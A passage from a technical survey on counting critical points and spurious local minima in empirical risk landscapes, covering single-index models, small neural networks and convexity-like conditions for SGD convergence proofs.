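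A linear loss without a signal, L(x) = (1/n) Σ aᵢ·x, provides a check. It equals the inner product of x with the average input, so it has exactly two critical points on the sphere, and its complexity should be zero. In the formula, ℓ′ = 1 and ℓ″ = 0, so A = 1 and every eigenvalue of the Hessian is −t, where t is the average of z. The most probable law with average t is a standard Gaussian shifted by t, whose relative entropy is t²/2. The terms in m drop out, and what remains is

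½(1 + log α) + max over t of [log|t| − αt²/2].

The maximum lies at t = 1/√α, or its negative, and the total is exactly zero.

The value of t reflects how the critical point depends on random fluctuations in the sample. At a random point of the sphere, the projections aᵢ·x average about zero. At the maximum of the loss they average 1/√α, or 0.5 for α = 4, although the inputs have no preferred direction. The formula has to include a search over ν because of this dependence on the sample.

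The 2019 paper by Maillard and colleagues presents the annealed formula as a theorem for smooth activations such as the hyperbolic tangent. The proof assumes that the Hessian is extremely unlikely to have eigenvalues very close to zero, which is plausible but hard to verify. The paper also derives a formula for the quenched complexity with the non-rigorous replica method. It does not determine which activations and values of α make the complexities positive.

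### Several hidden directions

*Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension* (Asgari, Montanari and Saeed, 2026) avoids the assumption on the Hessian and allows several hidden directions, as long as their number stays fixed as N grows. Its setting covers multiclass classification and, for sufficiently smooth losses, small two-layer networks.

They treat the predictions zᵢ as unknowns alongside the parameters and add the equations zᵢ = aᵢ·x. For fixed values of all the unknowns, each equation is linear in the data, so the enlarged system is Gaussian even though the gradient of the loss is not. With one parameter vector and one signal, the system has 2n + N dimensions instead of N. Its possible solutions lie on a curved surface, and much of the proof deals with the geometry of that surface.

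The result bounds from above the average number of local minima in any region defined by statistics of the parameters and predictions, such as all points whose estimation error lies between 0.4 and 0.5. The bound has the form exp(−nΦ), where Φ is the smallest value of an explicit rate function in the region. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the region contains any minimum is at most this average. If Φ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, that probability is at most about exp(−100), or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

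In favourable cases the rate function is zero for one combination of statistics and positive for all others. Asgari and colleagues call this rate trivialization. Every local minimum in the range the theorem covers then has nearly the same training loss and estimation error, and the bound gives the values of both. This is weaker than the usual trivialization because there may be more than one such minimum.

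For convex losses, rate trivialization provably occurs under mild conditions. A strictly convex loss has at most one minimum, but an upper bound on the average number of critical points could still be too loose to locate it. The convex case therefore tests whether the method can give sharp answers.

### A non-convex regression problem

In *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, Montanari and Saeed (2026) apply the bound to non-convex losses with a single parameter vector. They reduce the search over probability laws to an optimisation over a fixed number of parameters and prove sufficient conditions for rate trivialization once α exceeds a constant. Earlier general results of this type needed n to be at least of order N log N, so the number of samples per parameter had to grow with the dimension.

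Their main example is linear regression with the Tukey loss, which statisticians use when some labels are badly wrong. For a prediction error r between −1 and 1, the loss is (1 − (1 − r²)³)/6. Beyond that range it stays at 1/6, so an outlier can add only a limited amount to the total. This limit also makes the loss non-convex, because the loss curves downward for errors between about 0.45 and 1 in size.

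In the numerical example, most labels have an error of about ±0.35, and 2% have an error ten times as large. From heuristic arguments and simulations, Montanari and Saeed conjecture that the landscape trivializes at α ≈ 5 for this noise level. They ran gradient descent from 30 random starts on each of 30 data sets with N = 200, and repeated this for different values of α and the noise. Above the conjectured threshold, runs on the same data set almost always ended at the same minimum, whereas below it they ended at very different points.

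The proved threshold is much higher. With the noise in this example, their regression theorem requires α above 1000. Its general condition compares the largest curvature of the loss on one sample with the average curvature at different distances from the signal. The theorem also covers only a ball of fixed radius around the signal. Further out, where many errors lie on the flat part of the loss, the rate function becomes negative even at large α, so other minima may exist there, though with considerably higher loss.

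### Phase retrieval with a normalised loss

Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, computed the counts for phase retrieval with the loss

ℓ(z, s) = (z² − s²)²/(0.01 + s²).

The denominator makes the loss roughly a relative error, so rare samples with a large s do not dominate. It also keeps the second derivative with respect to z, which is (12z² − 4s²)/(0.01 + s²), above −4. The paper calls the constant in the denominator a, and its main results are for a = 0.01.

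The optimisation over ν becomes manageable because the best law has a known form, μₘ multiplied by the exponential of a weighted sum of known functions. For minima at a given loss, eight numbers have to be found numerically: six weights in this sum, the average A, and a number that describes the Hessian's spectrum.

Counting minima is harder than counting all critical points. The eigenvalue density shows what share of the eigenvalues is negative, so a single negative eigenvalue among thousands does not show up in it. Requiring the density to have no negative part therefore selects every critical point whose number of negative eigenvalues is a vanishing share of N. These low-index points include many saddles. The 2026 paper also requires that the loss not curve downward along the signal v. Every minimum satisfies this, so the result is an upper bound on the complexity of minima, tighter than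 the one from counting all low-index points.

At zero overlap and small α, the bound is positive for a band of loss values, and the most numerous minima have a loss inside this band. The band narrows as α grows and disappears at α ≈ 7.5. Above that value the bound is negative, so almost every data set has no spurious minima on the equator. The extra requirement first makes a difference at α ≈ 7.0. Without it, the bound would stay positive at every α.

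This is because critical points of low index remain on the equator at every finite α. As in the spiked model with the signal term −λm², the population loss has no slope on the equator to remove the critical points that sampling error creates. But it curves downward towards the signal, which turns the minima among them into saddles once there are enough data. Away from the equator, the slope of the population loss removes critical points of all kinds. At m = 0.4, the complexity of all critical points reaches zero at α ≈ 4.55.

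The formula also implies that, at a typical minimum, the lower edge of the Hessian's spectrum touches zero for every α at which the band exists. Such minima are only marginally stable, since some directions have almost no upward curvature. The most numerous minima of the p-spin function, those at the threshold level, are also marginally stable. Maillard and colleagues note that minima whose spectra have a clear gap above zero may exist in smaller numbers, but their calculation would not detect them.

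Another prediction is that at a typical minimum on the equator, z² is close to s² on most samples, even though x is perpendicular to the signal. At a random point of the equator, by contrast, z and s are independent. A minimum on the equator can fit the data this well because the loss ignores signs. If z ≈ s on half of the samples and z ≈ −s on the other half, the fit is good but the correlation between z and s is still zero. A good fit to the training labels is therefore no evidence that the parameter vector has found the signal.

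### How many is exponentially many?

At α = 6.5 and zero overlap, the bound on the complexity of minima is about 0.007. The table shows exp(0.007N), the corresponding number of minima to leading order:

| Dimension N | Samples n = 6.5N | exp(0.007N) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 650 | 2 |
| 512 | 3328 | 36 |
| 1000 | 6500 | 1100 |
| 10,000 | 65,000 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |

Exponential growth therefore need not mean many minima in small problems. At N = 512, the dimension that Maillard and colleagues used in their simulations, a growth rate of 0.007 gives about 36 minima. This leading-order estimate is also rough at this size, as it was for the minima of the cubic p-spin function, because factors that grow more slowly than exponentially can outweigh the exponential one. At N = 10,000 the exponential dominates, but the rounding of 0.007 alone leaves the count uncertain between about 10²⁸ and 10³³.

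### How the count can mislead

A positive value does not prove that minima exist, because it only bounds an average, which a few exceptional data sets can dominate. Montanari and Saeed report that this happens below the threshold in Tukey regression. In phase retrieval, the points at α = 6.5 may also fail to be minima, because a separate calculation in the 2026 paper finds a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector is partly aligned with the signal. A negative value of the bound excludes minima even if the bound is loose, provided the formula is correct. Therefore, 7.5 is an upper estimate of the α at which the last spurious minima on the equator disappear.

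The formula is less firmly established than the theorems, because Maillard and colleagues derived the reduction to a few numbers at the level of rigour usual in theoretical physics and have not proved that its solution is unique. In their searches, they always found a single solution for minima and low-index saddles, but they found two competing solutions for the count of all critical points in a small range of parameters. Their numerical procedure also becomes unreliable close to the signal.

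The method needs more samples (n) than parameters (N) unless the loss includes a penalty on the size of the parameters. If n is smaller than N, some directions are perpendicular to all n inputs. Moving the parameters along these directions doesn't change the predictions, so each minimum belongs to a continuous family and there are infinitely many minima. Asgari and colleagues show that their bound can still be informative for α ≤ 1 with a suitable convex penalty.

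The inputs must also be Gaussian. Asgari and colleagues point to results showing that the typical properties of the best fit are often the same for other input distributions, and they expect this to hold for at least some features of the rate function. This is hard to prove because the density of the gradient has no explicit formula for non-Gaussian inputs.

Their theorem also requires the second derivative of the loss on one sample to be bounded. The Tukey loss meets this condition, but the normalised loss for phase retrieval does not, because its second derivative grows like z². The theorem therefore does not directly cover the phase-retrieval counts, even though the bound has the same form.

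### A proof that the minima disappear

For phase retrieval, there is independent evidence that a fixed number of samples per parameter is enough to eliminate spurious local minima. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *The global landscape of phase retrieval II*, study losses of the form (z² − s²)²/(β|x|² + s²) with a constant β > 0. On the unit sphere, β = 0.01 gives the normalised loss. They prove that if n ≥ CN, then with probability at least 1 − exp(−cn) the only local minima are v and −v, where c and C depend only on β. The origin is a local maximum, and every other critical point is a strict saddle, meaning its Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. This agrees with the counts, in which minima disappear while saddles remain.

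The argument is simplest for a related loss whose denominator is s² alone. Cai and colleagues divide the space into regions and rule out spurious minima in each:

- Where x is short, with length at most 1/3, the loss curves downward along the signal.
- Where x is longer than v by some margin, the loss increases outward, so the gradient is not zero.
- At intermediate lengths, if x points well away from both v and −v, any critical point must still curve downward along the signal.
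- Close to v and −v the loss is strongly convex, which leaves room for one minimum at each.

With enough samples per parameter, the relevant averages over the data satisfy the necessary inequalities at every point of a region at once. The proof does not determine how many samples this takes, so it gives no numerical value for C and cannot be used to confirm the figure of 7.5. The domains also differ, as Cai and colleagues let the length of x vary, whereas the 2026 count fixes it at 1. A minimum on the sphere may not be a minimum in the full space, because changing the length of x may lower the loss.

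A fixed sample ratio that is sufficient for the normalised loss is not guaranteed to be sufficient for the plain loss (z² − s²)². The best result that Cai and colleagues cite for the plain loss needs n of order N log N, which they consider close to optimal because fourth powers of Gaussian variables occasionally take very large values.

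## Counting critical points in neural networks

The single-index models have one parameter vector, and the counts of their critical points assume Gaussian inputs. A neural network combines many parameter vectors, and no formula gives the number of critical points for a typical network trained on real data. But researchers can construct data sets that produce many minima, count the critical points that arise from symmetry, search for minima numerically, and classify every critical point of a few very simple networks.

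### One neuron with exponentially many minima

The smallest network is a single neuron, which has a weight vector x with N components and outputs σ(a·x) for an input a. The function σ is often the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve that rises from 0 to 1. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth (1996), in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, constructed sets of n examples on which the squared error of such a neuron has at least (n/N)^N local minima, with n/N rounded down.

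The construction starts with a single weight x. For one example with input a and label y, the error (y − σ(ax))² has a valley where σ(ax) = y and levels off on both sides, because σ(ax) approaches 0 or 1. Larger inputs make the valley narrower and bring it closer to x = 0.

Suppose one example has input 10 and label 0.55, and another has input 0.7 and label 0.25. Their error valleys lie near x = 0.02 and x = −1.57. Within each valley the error on the other example hardly changes, so the total error has both valleys. Its minimum near x = 0.01 is about 0.06, and its spurious minimum near x = −1.57 is about 0.30. Auer and colleagues prove that each added example can create another minimum if the inputs keep getting larger, so n examples can give n minima.

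The construction divides n examples into N groups, one for each weight, and the inputs in each group are non-zero only in that weight's coordinate. The total error is then a sum of N functions of one weight each, and each function has n/N minima. As with the sum of double wells, every combination of these minima is a minimum of the total error. Ten examples in two dimensions give 5² = 25 minima, and 40 examples in 20 dimensions give 2²⁰, or more than a million.

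The complexity of the minima is therefore at least log α when α is a whole number, and it grows with the amount of data. But in phase retrieval, more data per parameter removes spurious minima. The results differ because a signal generates the labels in phase retrieval, whereas no weight vector fits all the examples in this construction. Auer and colleagues show that if some weight vector fits every example, and σ and the loss are monotone, then the error never falls along a straight line leading away from that vector, so spurious minima are impossible.

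The number of critical points also depends on the loss. A logistic neuron trained with cross-entropy instead of squared error has a convex loss on every data set. The exponential count thus depends on a particular combination of neuron, loss and data, and Auer and colleagues left open whether natural data can produce it.

The construction requires a bounded loss, which rules out the rectified linear unit (ReLU), whose output, max(0, z), is unbounded. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) gives a similar construction for a single ReLU neuron, with one good and one bad minimum per coordinate. The only global minimum combines the good minima of all the coordinates, and the probability that a random start lies in the basin of a worse minimum approaches 1 exponentially fast as N grows.

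### Copies from symmetry

A two-layer network with h hidden neurons computes

f(a) = c₁σ(w₁·a) + c₂σ(w₂·a) + … + c_hσ(w_h·a),

where w_j is the incoming weight vector of neuron j and c_j is its outgoing weight. Exchanging two neurons, together with their weights, does not change f. A minimum with h distinct neurons therefore has h! copies, which is 3,628,800 for h = 10. If σ is an odd function such as the hyperbolic tangent, reversing the signs of both w_j and c_j also leaves f unchanged. This gives another factor of 2^h, for a total of about 3.7 billion copies.

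All copies of a critical point have the same loss, and the loss surface around each has the same shape. Having many copies therefore does not make training harder, so a useful count includes them as one point.

### Lines of critical points

Widening a network creates more critical points than permuting its neurons does. If we replace a neuron that has outgoing weight c with two copies that keep its incoming weights and have outgoing weights λc and (1 − λ)c, the network computes the same function for every real number λ. If the original network was at a critical point, the wider network's gradient is also zero, because each of its components is a multiple of a component of the original gradient. Fukumizu and Amari (1999) proved in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* that a single critical point of the narrower network becomes a line of critical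 points in the wider one.

Moving the two copies apart shows which points on the line are minima. Change their incoming weights to w + (1 − λ)δ and w − λδ, where δ is a small vector. The first-order changes in the output cancel, and for the loss ½Σ(f(aᵢ) − yᵢ)² what remains is a change of

½ λ(1 − λ) δᵀHδ, with H = c Σ (f(aᵢ) − yᵢ) σ″(w·aᵢ) aᵢaᵢᵀ.

The sign of λ(1 − λ) is positive between 0 and 1 and negative outside. If the original point is a minimum with a positive definite Hessian, Fukumizu and Amari's theorem gives three cases:

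| Eigenvalues of H | Minima on the line | Saddles on the line |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | λ between 0 and 1 | All other λ |
| All negative | λ below 0 or above 1 | λ from 0 to 1 |
| Both signs | None | All λ |

If the network has one input and no bias, H is a single number, so part of the line consists of minima unless H is zero. With N inputs, all N eigenvalues of H must have the same sign for this to happen. Minima on the line are spurious whenever the wider network can achieve a lower loss elsewhere. Fukumizu and Amari also use these lines to explain plateaus in training. Noise from online updates moves the parameters along a flat segment of minima until they reach the saddles, where the loss starts to fall again.

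*A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) extends the result to any number of copies of a neuron. If H, which the paper calls the inner Hessian, is positive definite, the minima are the points where every copy receives a positive share of the outgoing weight. If H is negative definite, a minimum requires exactly one share to be positive and all the others negative. Widening the network by duplicating a neuron at a saddle produces only saddles. These results assume smooth activations, which excludes ReLU.

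An entire network can collapse in this way. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) constructs data on which a wide sigmoid network has a spurious minimum where all neurons share the same incoming weight and bias, so the network computes only what a single neuron could.

### Counting pieces instead of points

A line of critical points contains infinitely many of them, so we can't count them individually. The Kac-Rice formula also fails because the loss is constant along the line, which gives the Hessian a zero eigenvalue and therefore a zero determinant. We can instead count the flat pieces that the critical points form, record the dimension and loss of each piece, and use the inner Hessian to determine which parts are minima.

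Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, count these pieces by width. A critical point with r distinct neurons extends to a network of width h by assigning each of the h neurons to one of the r originals, with every original used at least once. The number of assignments is

G(r, h) = r^h − C(r, 1)(r − 1)^h + C(r, 2)(r − 2)^h − …,

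where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from r. Each assignment gives a separate flat piece of dimension h − r for a network with one output. For h = r the formula gives r! isolated points, and G(3, 4) = 81 − 48 + 3 = 36.

The set of global minima with zero loss has more pieces, because the wider network may also contain neurons whose contributions cancel. In the simplest case, a neuron has zero outgoing weight and arbitrary incoming weights. At a point with non-zero loss, giving such a neuron a small outgoing weight would usually reduce the loss, so the point is not critical. With these neurons included, three distinct neurons in a network of width 4 give T(3, 4) = 60 pieces instead of 36. One extra neuron is also enough to connect all the pieces.

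The network's width determines which kind of piece is more numerous. Suppose a network needs at least 30 neurons to reach zero loss. Each distinct minimum of the 29-neuron network then gives 14.5 times as many pieces as the global minima at width 30, and 6.6 times as many at width 31. In very wide networks, the global minima have more pieces. Şimşek and colleagues bound the total ratio of pieces from smaller networks to pieces of global minima by (29/30)^h, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵ at h = 300, provided the smaller networks do not have too many distinct critical points.

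Their experiments show a similar trend in networks trained on labels from a target network with four neurons, using 50 random starts for each width. Only a fraction of the networks with five neurons reached a global minimum, while those with 45 neurons did so consistently. However, the number of pieces that make up the global minima does not determine how many starts reach them. For this target, the global minima have 360 pieces at width 5, compared with 150 for each distinct minimum of a three-neuron network, yet many runs failed to reach a global minimum.

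### Spurious minima in two-layer ReLU networks

The copies and lines above all come from smaller networks. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) examines whether networks have other spurious minima, using a setting without noise or sampling error. A target network adds the outputs of r ReLU neurons with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. The trained network has h neurons, with all outgoing weights fixed at 1. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and training minimises the population loss (half the mean squared error), which has an exact formula.

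They ran gradient descent from 1000 random starts for every target width up to 20 and every trained width from the target width to 20. Gradient descent only comes close to a critical point, so they used a computer-assisted proof to show that there is a minimum nearby. If the gradient is small enough, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is clearly positive and the third derivatives are bounded, then the loss on the surface of some small ball is higher than at its centre, so the ball must contain a minimum. In every confirmed case, this minimum was less than 2 × 10⁻⁶ from the point gradient descent had reached.

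| Target width r | Runs ending at a spurious minimum, h = r | With one extra neuron, h = r + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| 20 | 94% | not tested |

Experiments on trained networks with up to 20 neurons found no spurious minima when the trained network had at least two more neurons than the target. The results for trained and target networks of equal width (h = r) also hold when the input has more dimensions than the target has neurons, and for nearly all randomly drawn target networks if the input dimension is high enough.

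At the width-6 minimum, five neurons nearly match five of the target neurons, and each also points slightly towards the sixth target. The remaining neuron would have to match that sixth target but points largely away from it. The loss at this spurious minimum is 0.025, compared with about 1.02 for always predicting the average label, so the network still explains about 98% of the variance in the labels.

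This case also shows that counting minima can be a poor way to predict where training ends. The spurious minimum has 6 × 720 = 4320 copies, because any of the six targets can be the unmatched one and the trained neurons can appear in any order. The global minimum has 720 copies, but only three of 1000 runs ended at a spurious minimum.

Adding neurons can turn spurious minima into saddles. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove this for some highly symmetric minima and prove that less symmetric ones require more added neurons. But *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) proves that when inputs have two components and outgoing weights are positive, a spurious minimum exists at every width of three or more neurons. This is because one neuron can split into several with the same direction while the point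 remains a minimum, similar to the case of a positive inner Hessian.

These results are compatible, because a minimum can exist yet attract few or no training runs. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) describe the minima of such networks exactly with a small set of summary statistics and group them into discrete families. They find that adding neurons changes how stable these minima are and how easily training reaches them, and that global minima attract more of the runs.

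### The saddle-point picture and the spin-glass model

No comparable list of minima exists for large networks, so researchers used random functions as a model. In 2014, Dauphin and colleagues proposed that saddles, rather than bad minima, are the main obstacle in training. They argued by analogy with random Gaussian functions, where nearly all minima lie close to the lowest loss, as in the p-spin function. In their experiments, the critical points of neural networks followed the same pattern. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2015) noted that this work offered no theoretical reason for the similarity, and tried to supply one.

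They start from an exact description of a ReLU network with one output. Its output is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input times the product of the weights along it, or nothing if some neuron on the path is inactive. With p layers of weights, every product has p factors, just as in the p-spin function. Several assumptions turn this resemblance into an identity:

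- Every path has its own independent Gaussian input. In a real network, all paths that start at the same input share its value.
- Every path is active with the same probability, independently of the inputs. In a real network, the inputs and weights determine which paths are active.
- The network has relatively few distinct weights, and all products of p of them occur about equally often.
- The squares of the weights add up to a constant, which confines them to a sphere.

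Under these assumptions, the loss is the p-spin function up to constants. Choromanska and colleagues therefore concluded that bad minima should be rare in large networks, and conjectured that stochastic gradient descent ends at a good one.

The assumptions are far from true even for a small network. A network with 100 inputs, 25 hidden neurons and one output has 2500 paths from input to output. The model replaces its 100 inputs with 2500 independent ones and its 2525 weights with √2500 = 50. Choromanska and colleagues themselves call the assumptions "possibly unrealistic".

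The treatment of the labels is a more basic problem. For the absolute error, the model sets the size of every label to the largest output the network can produce, so the label contributes only a constant and the landscape is the same whatever the network has to learn. The model therefore describes pure noise, and a signal can change the number and position of the critical points considerably. The model also lacks the lines of critical points that arise when a network contains duplicate neurons.

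To test the model, Choromanska and colleagues trained 1000 networks at each of five widths, from 25 to 500 hidden neurons, on small images of handwritten digits. The final losses became more similar as the width increased. For 25 hidden neurons, at most about 1.5% of the Hessian's eigenvalues were negative at the points where training ended. These findings agree with the model's predictions but are weak evidence for it, because the networks had a single hidden layer, for which p = 2, and the 2-spin function has no spurious minima.

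The experiments also kept the task fixed while the network grew, so they tested the effect of extra neurons. In Safran and Shamir's experiments with h = r, the target grew with the network, and larger networks ended at spurious minima more often.

Later work kept the random matrices but relied less on the p-spin function. In *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, Baskerville (2023) first extended the spin-glass model to general activation functions and again obtained low-index critical points arranged in bands. He then examined the Hessians of real networks and found that the spacings between neighbouring eigenvalues follow random-matrix statistics. This local agreement, which he uses as the starting assumption for new models of the Hessian, does not require the overall eigenvalue density to be a semicircle or the loss to be a Gaussian function. The assumption is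 better tested than that of independent paths, but it concerns curvature at given parameter values and does not by itself give the number of minima of a particular network.

### Two cases with complete answers

For very simple networks, it is possible to describe every critical point. *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova, 2026) does this for networks with one input, biases and the activation z³, a simpler function than the running example z³ − 3z. The target is a straight line on an interval, and the loss is the squared error integrated over that interval.

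Three neurons can represent the line exactly, since (t + 1)³ + (t − 1)³ − 2t³ = 6t. Two neurons can only approximate it, but they can do so arbitrarily closely, since [(M + t)³ − (M − t)³]/(6M²) = t + t³/(3M²), which approaches t as M grows. With one or two neurons, the loss therefore has no global minimum, and any sequence of parameters whose loss tends to zero must diverge.

A critical point is a global minimum if the neurons' cubes have three or more different centres. No critical point has exactly two centres, and all spurious minima have a single centre, at the midpoint of the interval. For the line y = t between −1 and 1, the network at such a minimum computes 1.4t³, the best fit by a single cube. Its loss is 0.107, compared with 0.667 for the best constant.

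A point with this function is a minimum if exactly one neuron contributes a rising curve and all the others contribute falling ones. It is a saddle if two or more rise or if any neuron contributes nothing. Ding and colleagues found the same rule for copies of a neuron with a negative definite inner Hessian. Ten contributing neurons can have 1023 patterns of rising and falling curves, since at least one must rise, and only ten of these patterns give minima. Spurious minima therefore exist at every width, but the share of patterns that give saddles grows with width. The classification also shows that the loss has no local maxima.

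Linear networks, in which every neuron passes on its weighted input unchanged, have no spurious minima under mild conditions. The simplest example in *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) has two weights v and w and the loss ½(1 − vw)². Its critical points are a saddle at the origin and the global minima that make up the curve vw = 1. Lejay and colleagues prove that linear networks with any number of layers have no spurious minima under the squared loss as long as no input variable is a linear combination of the others in the training data. Earlier proofs also needed conditions on the labels or on the singular values of the problem.

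The number of critical points can still grow exponentially if we count the distinct functions the network computes at them. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the target map splits into 20 independent components of different strengths. If every layer is wide enough, the network can fit any subset of these components and leave out the rest, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, distinct functions at critical points. Only the function that fits all 20 components corresponds to a minimum. Each function can arise from many sets of weights, and Lejay and colleagues list finding a closed formula for all the critical weight matrices as an open problem.

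## Checking whether the loss is convex enough for a convex guarantee

A single saddle makes a loss non-convex, so nearly every learning problem counted so far has a non-convex loss. A convex guarantee may still be useful for some of them, because its proof uses convexity in only one step. That step can hold for a non-convex loss, or fail by so little that the guarantee is only weakened.

### What the proof uses

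Consider SGD with a constant step size, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηgₜ, where gₜ is a noisy gradient whose average is ∇L(xₜ). Let x* be a global minimum, L* its loss, and D the distance from the starting point to x*. Let G² be an upper bound on the average squared length of gₜ. Expanding the square gives

‖xₜ₊₁ − x*‖² = ‖xₜ − x*‖² − 2η(xₜ − x*)·gₜ + η²‖gₜ‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. This is true for any loss. The step that needs convexity is the inequality

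L(xₜ) − L* ≤ (xₜ − x*)·∇L(xₜ).

It means that if we extend the slope at xₜ in a straight line to x*, we arrive at or below L*. With this inequality, each step reduces the squared distance to x* by at least 2η(L(xₜ) − L*) − η²G² on average. When we add up T steps, the intermediate distances cancel. The total reduction cannot exceed D², so dividing by 2ηT gives

average of L(xₜ) − L* over the run ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

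The best step size is D/(G√T), which makes the right-hand side DG/√T. With D = 10, G = 1 and 10,000 steps, the step size is 0.1 and the average loss is within 0.1 of the minimum. Halving this bound takes four times as many steps.

Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, set out this derivation and note that it does not need full convexity. The inequality only has to hold between x* and the points that training visits. Because the proof adds up the inequalities, it is enough for them to hold on average over the run.

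The two single-index examples show how far off the bound can be when the inequality fails. On the sphere, D is at most 2 and G² is proportional to N, so the formula would predict a number of samples proportional to N for both activations. Because of differences in G and in the height of the loss, the cubic activation would need about eight times as many samples as phase retrieval. In the simulations by Ben Arous and colleagues at N = 3000, runs with the cubic activation from random starts used 300 times as many.

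### Symmetric copies and curved valleys

If a convex function has two global minima, every point on the line between them is also a global minimum. In phase retrieval, v and −v both fit the labels perfectly, but their midpoint is the zero vector, which predicts 0 for every input. Its population loss is the average of (a·v)⁴, which is 3, so the loss is not convex.

Neural networks fail the test because reordering the neurons in a hidden layer produces copies of a solution with the same loss. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) describes these copies for every hidden layer of a deep network. In Safran and Shamir's ReLU setting with two neurons, let v₁ and v₂ be the perpendicular weight vectors of the target. The parameters (v₁, v₂) and (v₂, v₁) both have zero loss. At their midpoint, both neurons have the weight vector (v₁ + v₂)/2, and the mean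 squared error is 0.18, or 27% of the variance of the labels.

*Git Re-Basin* (2022) measures such failures by the loss barrier, the highest loss on the line between two networks minus the average loss at its ends. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and Denton, 2024) describes a strong claim from earlier work, that reordering neurons is the only source of non-convexity. If so, two separately trained networks would have almost no barrier between them once we put their neurons in matching order. Sharma and colleagues find support for a weaker version, in which one reordering aligns two networks at every step of their training.

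The strong claim cannot be true of every network. Safran and Shamir's two-layer ReLU networks have spurious minima, and reordering cannot make them global because it never changes the loss. A low barrier is only partial evidence of convexity, because it concerns a single line and a convex loss must be convex along every line.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, show that convexity can fail even in an arbitrarily small region around a global minimum. If a model has more parameters than samples (α below 1), fitting the data means solving n equations in N unknowns, and the solutions typically form a surface of dimension N − n. This surface is flat for a linear model but generally curved for a non-linear one, so a straight line between two nearby solutions leaves it. The loss is zero at both solutions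 but positive on the line between them, so it is not convex there.

The smallest example has two weights a and b and the loss (ab − 1)², which is the loss of the two-weight linear network apart from a factor of 2. At the origin its Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2. The global minima form the curve ab = 1, which contains the points (1, 1) and (1.2, 0.833). At their midpoint, (1.1, 0.917), ab is 1.0083 and the loss is about 0.00007. The loss at the midpoint remains positive however close together the two minima are.

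The Hessian leads to the same conclusion. Its determinant is 4(1 − ab)(3ab − 1), which is negative wherever ab is greater than 1, so one eigenvalue is negative immediately beyond the curve of minima. At (1.1, 1.1), the eigenvalues are 5.26 and −0.42.

Models with more samples than parameters usually have isolated minima, and the loss is convex near each one. Cai and colleagues proved this near v and −v for phase retrieval with the normalised loss. But ReLU networks have curved valleys whatever the number of samples, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. A penalty on the size of the weights can remove this freedom to rescale. Adding 0.01(a² + b²) to the loss in the example leaves only two minima, near (0.995, 0.995) and (−0.995, −0.995), with Hessian eigenvalues of 3.96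 and 0.04. The loss is then convex close to each minimum, but not between them.

### Conditions weaker than convexity

Several weaker conditions can replace convexity in a convergence proof. In the table, θ is a constant between 0 and 1, and μ is a positive constant.

| Condition | Inequality | Where it must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity | L(x) − L(y) ≤ (x − y)·∇L(x) | All x and y |
| Convexity along the path | L(x) − L(y) ≤ (x − y)·∇L(x) | All x and y that one training run visits |
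| Star-convexity | L(x) − L* ≤ (x − x*)·∇L(x) | All x, for one fixed global minimum x* |
| Quasar-convexity | θ(L(x) − L*) ≤ (x − x*)·∇L(x) | All x, for one fixed global minimum x* |
| Aiming | θ(L(x) − L*) ≤ (x − x*)·∇L(x) | All x, where x* is the global minimum nearest to x |
| Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) | 2μ(L(x) − L*) ≤ ‖∇L(x)‖² | All x |

Convexity implies every condition in the table except PL. The function x⁴ is convex but violates PL near zero, where its squared gradient shrinks faster than its value. Conversely, x² + 3 sin²x satisfies PL with 2μ ≈ 0.35 but is not star-convex. Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues (2024) also note in *Loss Landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization* that quasar-convexity, aiming and PL do not generally imply one another.

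Convexity along the path is the weakest assumption about the landscape, because it concerns only a single run. If the run ends near a global minimum, we can use the end point as x* in the proof. Bu and colleagues cite experiments from 2019 in which SGD followed a star-convex path to the minimum of a neural network's loss. But we can check a condition on the path only after the run, so a theorem that assumes it guarantees nothing beforehand.

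Star-convexity does cover starting points in advance. It allows the loss to curve downward in places, as long as the loss rises steeply enough in the direction away from x* at every point. Curved valleys violate this condition. At (1.2, 0.85), for example, the loss (ab − 1)² is 0.0004, but with (1, 1) as x*, the right-hand side of the inequality is −0.0004. A gradient step therefore moves away from (1, 1), towards a nearer minimum. The aiming condition avoids this by measuring progress towards the nearest minimum.

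Star-convexity, quasar-convexity, aiming and PL all exclude saddles and spurious minima, because at a critical point each inequality reduces to L(x) ≤ L*. A single critical point with loss above L* therefore rules out all four on any region that contains it. The population loss for phase retrieval has an equator of such points.

### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

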